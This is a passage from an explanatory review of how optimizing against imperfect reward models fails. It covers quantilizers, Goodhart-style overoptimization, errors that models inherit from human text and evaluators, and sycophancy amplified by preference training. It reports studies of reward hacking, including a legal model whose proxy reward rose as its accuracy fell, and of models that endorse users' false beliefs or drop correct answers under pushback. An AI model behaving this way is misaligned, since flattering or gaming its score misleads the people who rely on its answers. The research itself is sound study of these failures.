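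Taylor's result applies to any cost that can't go below zero, including harms that nobody thought to put in the score. Sampling at random from the top 10% of the base policy's outputs has an expected cost at most ten times that of sampling from the base policy itself, and for the top 1% the cap is a hundred times. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold cap, but quantilization gets the highest expected score of any method with a given cap. On average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks an output at the 95th percentile of the base policy's scores, while best-of-10 picks one at the 91st.

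The base distribution can be the actions a person would be likely to take. MIRI's example is an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by making people die of something else first. If people would almost never choose that plan, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it either, even if it scores very well. Taylor also considered the objection that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer would avoid this if handing the decision to a maximizer were very unusual in its base distribution.

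The guarantee weakens when decisions repeat. A quantilizer that takes the top 10% at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be without selection. Taylor showed that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A tenfold increase in expected harm may be acceptable when that harm is tiny, but not when it is already large.

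### Starting from a human imitator

If the base policy perfectly imitates a particular lawyer, then before any selection the assistant fails in each way exactly as often as she does. Best-of-N selection can make any given failure up to N times as likely, and a quantilizer can make it up to $1/q$ times as likely.

How reassuring this cap is depends on how rare the failure was before selection. If the lawyer would invent a clause once in 100,000 answers, best-of-100 selection could raise that to at most once in 1,000. For mistakes she makes in more than 1% of her answers, the cap exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The cap is also a worst case, because selection makes mistakes rarer when the judge notices them, as with the visibly wrong answers in the example.

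Selection starts from the base policy's error rate, which can be higher than the error rate of the person it imitates because imitation is imperfect. A lawyer may never invent clauses, while a model trained on her answers does so in one of every thousand answers. If the judge prefers answers with invented clauses, best-of-100 selection raises that rate to 9.5%. The lawyer's own rate is 0%, so the system's rate can't be expressed as a multiple of hers.

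### When the score is true value plus error

The answers in the lease example fall into sharp groups, but real scores vary continuously. A common way to analyse them is to write the score as $S = V + X$, where $V$ is an answer's true value and $X$ is the error. As Wahi observes, $X$ does no harm if it is the same for every answer, because the ranking stays correct, so the damage comes from errors that differ between answers.

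Let $V$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1. Let $X$ be independent of $V$ and also normal, with average 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. An answer with score $j$ then has expected true value

$$E[V \mid S=j] = \frac{j}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Gao and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula. If the error varies as much as the true value, so that $\sigma^2 = 1$, the true value is on average half the score. The best of ten answers has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, and the best of 1,000 averages 4.58 and 2.29. The judge overestimates the winner by more as the number of answers grows, just as the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated what the item was worth. Each extra answer still raises the winner's average true value, but by less and less.

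That changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ above 1. Compare an average answer, whose true value is 0, with one whose true value is 2, which is better than about 98% of answers. To score above 100, the average answer needs an error above 100 and the excellent one needs an error above 98. The excellent answer is only 6% more likely to score that high, so such a score is almost no evidence of quality. If the error were normal with variance 1, the excellent answer would be about 80 million times as likely as the average one to score above 10.

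Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this happens. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider keeping only answers whose score exceeds a threshold and raising the threshold without limit. The expected true value of what remains falls back to the base policy's average under these conditions:

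- The error and the true value are independent.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed.
- The true value has a finite average, and its tail is thinner than the error's by a factor that grows faster than the threshold.

Under these conditions, extreme selection produces answers that are, on average, no better or worse than the base policy's. If instead the error has a very thin tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

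Kwa and colleagues also examine the KL divergence penalty that RLHF uses to limit drift from the base policy. When the score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with KL divergence close to zero by giving a tiny share of the probability to enormously overrated outputs. This result does not require independence. It shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues think a different outcome is more likely under the usual penalty.

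To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores. The scores appeared light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing against these reward models should never make answers worse. In experiments, it often does. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is likely because the errors depend on quality, as in the lease example, where the judge is most wrong about a particular kind of bad answer.

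When the error depends on quality, selecting for high scores can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their cases, the score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average quality and noisy for the rest. Very high scores then almost always go to near-average answers with lucky errors. They report that as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the answers above it falls to the average, 0. It should instead approach 1, because the better near-average answers need less luck to pass the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving quality, whereas if the error were independent of quality, expected quality would grow without bound.

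### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how true quality changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human evaluators. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

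The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. Increasing the size of the model under optimization from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not worsen overoptimization.

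The experiment measures only how badly a reward model copies its judge. Because the gold model defines what is good, the experiment leaves out any mistakes that human judges make, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Selection works the same way mathematically if the human is the imperfect copy and the truth is the gold standard, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments with people.

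*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning to methods such as direct preference optimization. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways true quality can change as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the start. Its theorem that true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point is stated for any true reward, which is too general. In the version of the lease example with a few superb answers at the top, the share of correct answers rises to 94% at five draws, drops to 75% at 69 and then recovers. The theorem needs a further condition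 on how quality varies with score.

Khalaf and colleagues did find the rise and fall in their experiments, both with a proxy they had deliberately made wrong about its highest-scoring answers and with proxies trained on a gold model's comparisons, a quarter of which were mislabelled. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied where the errors lay. When the proxy reversed the order of the best answers, performance looked acceptable at low KL divergence and collapsed as the divergence grew. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks high-quality answers accurately.

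On problems with a checkable answer, no gold model is necessary. Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and found that accuracy under best-of-N rose above the base policy's and then declined as N grew. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and eventually fails almost every time. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

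$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that happens at about seven answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A small change in how widely the judge's opinions of wrong answers vary can therefore decide whether selection is safe at practical values of N.

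Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model from maths and programming benchmarks. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which raises the risk that the top-scoring answer in a large pool is wrong. As the pool grew, accuracy rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect judge, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

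Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far optimization can go with a given amount of human judgment. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond the point where $K$ is about $\log M$, more optimization brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, this means that N should grow no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data helps slowly, since by this formula 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raise the ceiling by about 40%.

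They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192. The formula fitted the peaks closely, but for the smallest proxy it was hardly better than one using $\log M$ without the square root. The general trend held when random mistakes changed about a third of the labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that every evaluator makes in the same direction don't, and their model doesn't include mistakes of that kind.

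The pattern also appears outside chatbots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, where a verifier chooses among N candidate movements. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one, helped modestly at N = 75, but no single setting was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding violations.

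*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning and tested it on 84 held-out questions. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while true accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had also grown by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

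## Evidence that models repeat errors people make

Best-of-N starts from the base policy's mistakes, many of which come from people. A model can pick up human errors in three ways even when nobody searches for outputs that evaluators approve of. If many people write down a false belief, the model learns to predict text that contains it during pretraining, the first stage of training. A contractor can make a mistake in a demonstration, which the model then imitates. Evaluators can repeatedly get the same kind of question wrong, so that their labels teach a false rule.

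### False beliefs in the training text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gave an early demonstration that models copy errors from text. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but that was because it had not learned its training text well enough.

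The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question did so on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

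The researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so models might have answered the remaining ones wrongly for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question of the same form. Larger models did better on those. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and in a second family of models, which had not been used to choose the questions, the larger models also did worse.

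The misconceptions probably did come from people, but GPT-3 gave false answers to 42% of the TruthfulQA questions, while the human participant gave false answers to 6%. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers picked questions that GPT-3 tended to fail and the participant could look things up. TruthfulQA is better evidence of where the errors came from than of how often people make them.

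Newer models no longer follow the 2021 pattern. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Even base models, which have had only pretraining, seem to improve with size, but they still score well below chat models of similar general ability. Evans and colleagues take this gap as a sign that later training, such as RLHF, makes models more truthful.

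High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA call for some caution. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with a choice between two answers and found little sign that models had exploited the flaw. But *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface cues in the two-answer version, including an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, also help tell true answers from false ones without the question. The 2021 result does not have this problem, because the models wrote their own answers and the researchers judged them.

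### Cognitive biases before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers, like the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT. People write many of these answers, so the model could pick up their habits of reasoning at this stage.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, looked for three well-known human biases in models before and after tuning:

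- **The decoy effect.** Adding a clearly inferior third product changes which of two others people choose.
- **The certainty effect.** People tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.
- **Belief bias.** People judge an argument's logic partly by whether its conclusion sounds true.

For each bias, the researchers wrote a neutral set of questions and a loaded set, and measured how much the model's choices changed between the two. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the largest possible shift in the direction people shift, and −1 means the largest possible shift in the opposite direction. Belief bias has two scores, one for how much more often a model accepts a valid argument when the conclusion is believable, and one for how much more often it rejects an invalid argument when the conclusion is unbelievable. The table leaves out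 the decoy effect and adds OLMo, a model from the team's later study.

| Model, before → after tuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci → DaVinci-003) | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
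| OLMo → OLMo-SFT | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

In the 2023 study, tuned models usually showed much stronger biases. DaVinci-002, which had instruction tuning, scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, and DaVinci-003, which also had RLHF, scored 0.67. That would fit the idea that training for approval amplifies biases, but OpenAI has not published exactly how its models differ.

A low score before tuning doesn't prove that a bias was absent. A model that can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones is unlikely to show belief bias, and among the GPT-3 models the more accurate ones were also more biased. When the researchers showed the untuned Mistral a few examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. The other untuned models still scored low. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether the biases came from pretraining,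 tuning or both.

To separate these causes, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the tuning data of two models whose biases moved in different directions. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each collection separately, using three random seeds per combination, which produced twelve tuned models. The seeds change the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters. To save computing, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

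They then tested the models for 32 biases. In one test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, a manager must decide how much testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. In the version with the anchor, the manager is first asked whether they intend to assign more than 74%. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates so they could measure the distance between any two models.

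Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. When the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, the average distance between groups was 12% larger than the average distance within them. When they grouped by tuning data, the difference was only 4% and was not statistically significant. They also used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, which still means loose groups, and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. The same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

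Scores for individual biases varied a lot between seeds. Three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

The table above complicates the claim that pretraining is the main source. Both models scored close to zero on all three measures before tuning, and tuning moved OLMo's score on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning brings out, but their experiment never observes that bias directly. It does show that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice between these two sets of tuning data. On valid arguments, for instance, OLMo averaged −0.20 with one set and −0.23 with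 the other, while T5 averaged 0.10 and 0.08.

The two studies are compatible if tuning makes biases visible and the starting model largely determines which ones appear. "Pretraining" here includes architecture as well as text, since OLMo and T5 have different architectures.

### Random and systematic mistakes in labels

The same number of errors in evaluators' labels can do more or less damage depending on which answers they affect. Suppose evaluators mislabel 10% of the lease assistant's answers, and 10% of leases have an important schedule near the end. If the errors are random, 90% of the labels for those leases are still right, so a model fits the labels best by taking the schedule into account. If all the errors are on those leases, every label for them is wrong, and the model fits the labels best by ignoring the schedule.

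Adding evaluators reduces only random errors. If each evaluator errs independently 30% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is wrong about 8% of the time. But if all eleven stop reading at page 12, the vote is no better than a single evaluator at catching mistakes on later pages.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as part of studying whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak language model as the supervisor. It labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and they fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels.

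In one experiment, a student model trained by a supervisor whose answers it could reproduce exactly did little better than that supervisor. A student trained instead on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, was substantially more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to the reproducible supervisor's labels, the student removed most of them but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor. In a further test, with the total number of errors fixed, students learned the mistakes much faster when these all fell on the longest questions.

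In the main experiments, the student's mistakes came only partly from its supervisor. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap in accuracy between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It also agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if it shared some of the mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. An extra training term that encouraged confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor, reduced this copying. With that term, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks.

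Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had never learned to predict small models' outputs, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be easy for future models to reproduce.

Later work has mostly examined why students don't absorb all of their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training constrains it more strongly or differently, or its training stops before it learns the mistakes. The paper first studies the effect of the number of teacher-labeled examples in a simple case without any of these, in which student and teacher have the same capacity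 and the student trains until it converges. When the student is larger than the teacher, its size also matters.

Another approach relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form:

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{disagreement} - \varepsilon)$$

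If the teacher's error is 0.20, the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.08 and the leftover term $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13. A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly has no disagreement, so the formula guarantees no gain. The result often depends on strong assumptions, such as that the student can represent the correct answer exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that such theories typically don't guarantee that practical training will achieve the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the gain is at least as large as the disagreement, and warns against training the student so long that it overfits the teacher's labels.

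Teachers with a consistent bias resemble human evaluators more closely. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with misleading patterns, such as ones linked to demographic groups. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. This would help the lease assistant only if it were less confident where its evaluators had misled it.

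### Evaluators under strain

Shared working conditions might lead evaluators to make the same systematic mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who judge distressing material under sustained strain may start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measurements of evaluators or models. Most of the evidence it cites on strain comes from content moderation, with little from people who compare AI answers.

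Hiring more evaluators wouldn't remove a bias caused by strain. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from strained evaluators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, however many evaluators take part. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

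Checking the reward model against evaluators' choices would miss the shift if the same strained people made those choices. Training for approval could then enlarge the shift. A preference that moves from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the favoured answer's reward, and with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, that increase more than triples the answer's odds against the alternative.

The proposed pilot would use 200 prompts to compare one open model at three stages of training. According to the paper, it could show whether the measures of emotional style work, but not whether strain on evaluators caused any difference. Testing for that effect would require records of evaluators' working conditions or controlled experiments with evaluators.

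### Whose errors, and whether people passed them on

The people who wrote a model's pretraining text are usually not the people who evaluate the model. If an assistant learned a myth about tenants' rights from web pages, the lawyers who rate its answers may know better, and an exact simulation of one of them might never repeat the myth. Finding a bias in pretraining therefore does not show that the evaluators share it. The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments are even less like human evaluators, because their errors were those of small language models.

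A model can resemble people without having learned the error from them. After tuning, OLMo accepted valid arguments less often when they concerned real things and had believable conclusions, and rejected invalid arguments about real things more often. A tendency to answer "invalid" whenever an argument mentions real things would produce both results and have little to do with belief bias. Taken alone, the 0.53 on invalid arguments looks like a strong human bias. The decoy scores in the 2023 study had similar problems. The original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, and Flan-T5 nearly always preferred the more expensive product even before the decoy appeared.

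Neither study of cognitive biases gave its questions to people, so the scores show whether a model is biased in the same direction as people but not whether it errs about as often. That comparison is needed to call a failure inherited in the strict sense.

Stronger evidence would come from pretraining the same model on different collections of text and then tuning each copy identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive. They suggest tracing biases to particular training examples and tracking the scores during pretraining.

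## Sycophancy as a shared preference that training amplifies

Suppose a client tells the lease assistant she is fairly sure she can leave on six months' notice and asks it to confirm this, but the schedule on page 240 rules it out for the first five years. An assistant that agrees in order to please her is sycophantic, because it endorses a false belief she has revealed. Agreeing with a true belief isn't sycophancy in this sense, and neither is a mistake the assistant would have made without knowing what she thought.

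Sycophancy is the usual example of an amplified failure, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the training text and how much evaluators' preferences add.

### Before training for approval

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asked a related question with two possible answers. Large models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's view. The preference was about as strong in models trained without reinforcement learning. The researchers suggested that the preference came from internet discussions, where people often talk with others who share their views.

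*OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. Two base models agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and larger base models agreed no more than smaller ones. Some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. One of the Anthropic researchers suspected a difference in the statistic, and a commenter noticed a difference in the prompt, but correcting for each barely changed the numbers.

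Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a user's claim moves two models equally far, by 2 units of log-odds, toward a wrong answer. A model that favoured the right answer by 3 units, or about 20 to 1, keeps it, while a model that favoured it by 1 unit switches.

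The researchers therefore measured the lead and the movement separately, in 13 checkpoints from five lineages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of training, and a lineage is a base model with the models trained from it. Before a multiple-choice question, they inserted a claim that a particular option was right. Every base model gave such claims some weight, and gave more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. This ranking largely survived later training, with base models and their released descendants putting pairs of claims in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it moved the models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

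The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user doubted a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it. The released models often abandoned answers they held loosely, and most still gave up some that they held firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. Perez and colleagues had measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt, while several of the studies that attribute sycophancy to later training had measured whether models gave in to an objection.

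Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that base models were much less susceptible even when the misleading cue was in the prompt. Across seven kinds of cue, four of the five base models changed at most 4% as many answers as their tuned versions did. Llama's base model changed 11, against about 5,950 for the tuned version. These counts include a change only if the model answers the question correctly without the cue, so a base model that handles the prompt format badly could score low without resisting the cues. But traces of the cues inside the networks were also three to five times weaker before tuning. The traces were clearest for a suggested answer, the cue closest to the claims that Yao and colleagues tested.

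The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model changed more answers than its trained version. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this explains the result, but it means that a base model's habits may not come directly from human writing.

### Two stages of later training

Preference training, in which an instruction-tuned model learns from comparisons, is the only one of the usual training stages that optimizes for evaluators' choices. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three families of open models at each stage in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disputed it, how often it sided with the user's opinion, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

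| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
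| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after instruction tuning came in OLMo 3's last training stage, when its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. That stage rewarded checkable answers rather than anyone's approval.

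These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. AI models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, so a model trained on that data can pick up habits the earlier models developed to win approval.

A pressure test that tracks only the average score can also miss changes in where a model fails. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They planted a verdict on a moral story, such as whether giving peanut cookies to an allergic friend was wrong, and measured how far the user's reply changed it. Most lineages gave way before any post-training, which then typically raised or lowered the average by about 0.11 on a probability scale. But which stories a released model gave way on was mostly determined during its own post-training, and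 models trained from the same base gave way on different stories.

### What evaluators prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in evaluators' comparisons of answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of Anthropic's comparisons, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the evaluator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

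In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer endorsing a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. For the hardest ones, Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling reduced one form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but this form became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. That training started from a different model, and sycophancy was already present when it began.

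Evaluators may also favour agreement because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two possibilities in three sets of human comparisons. They calculated how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws evaluators from five countries.

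For valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Evaluators therefore don't share one general preference for flattery. A reward model trained on the judgments of evaluators who rightly favoured agreement with true claims might still reward agreement with false ones. In that case the error would come from the learning process, since no evaluator judged wrongly.

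Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy. The Meta researchers trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it wrongly agreed with users about 3 points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

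### From a preference to a higher rate

A small preference among evaluators can have a large effect on a model, or none. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out when each happens. For a question that reveals a false belief, let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The base policy is the model that preference training starts from, which has usually had instruction tuning.

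Shapira and colleagues prove that ideal training with a drift penalty, which gives each answer the weight $e^{r/\beta}$, changes the share of endorsing answers by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

with both the covariance and the average taken over the base policy's answers. The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when endorsing answers tend to get the larger weights.

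Let $p$ be the share of endorsing answers under the base policy, $m_1$ their average weight, and $m_0$ the average weight of correcting answers. The change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the lease assistant wrongly agrees with the client 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.11 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agreeing answers get three times the weight relative to the correcting ones, and the rate of wrong agreement rises to 43%.

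The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always answers the same way. If the assistant wrongly agrees once in 1,000 answers, the same reward raises that to about three in 1,000. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that stays confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes is effectively safe from amplification. This holds only while the weights stay moderate. If answers endorsing the user's belief got 1,000 times the weight of other answers, the same assistant would wrongly agree half the time.

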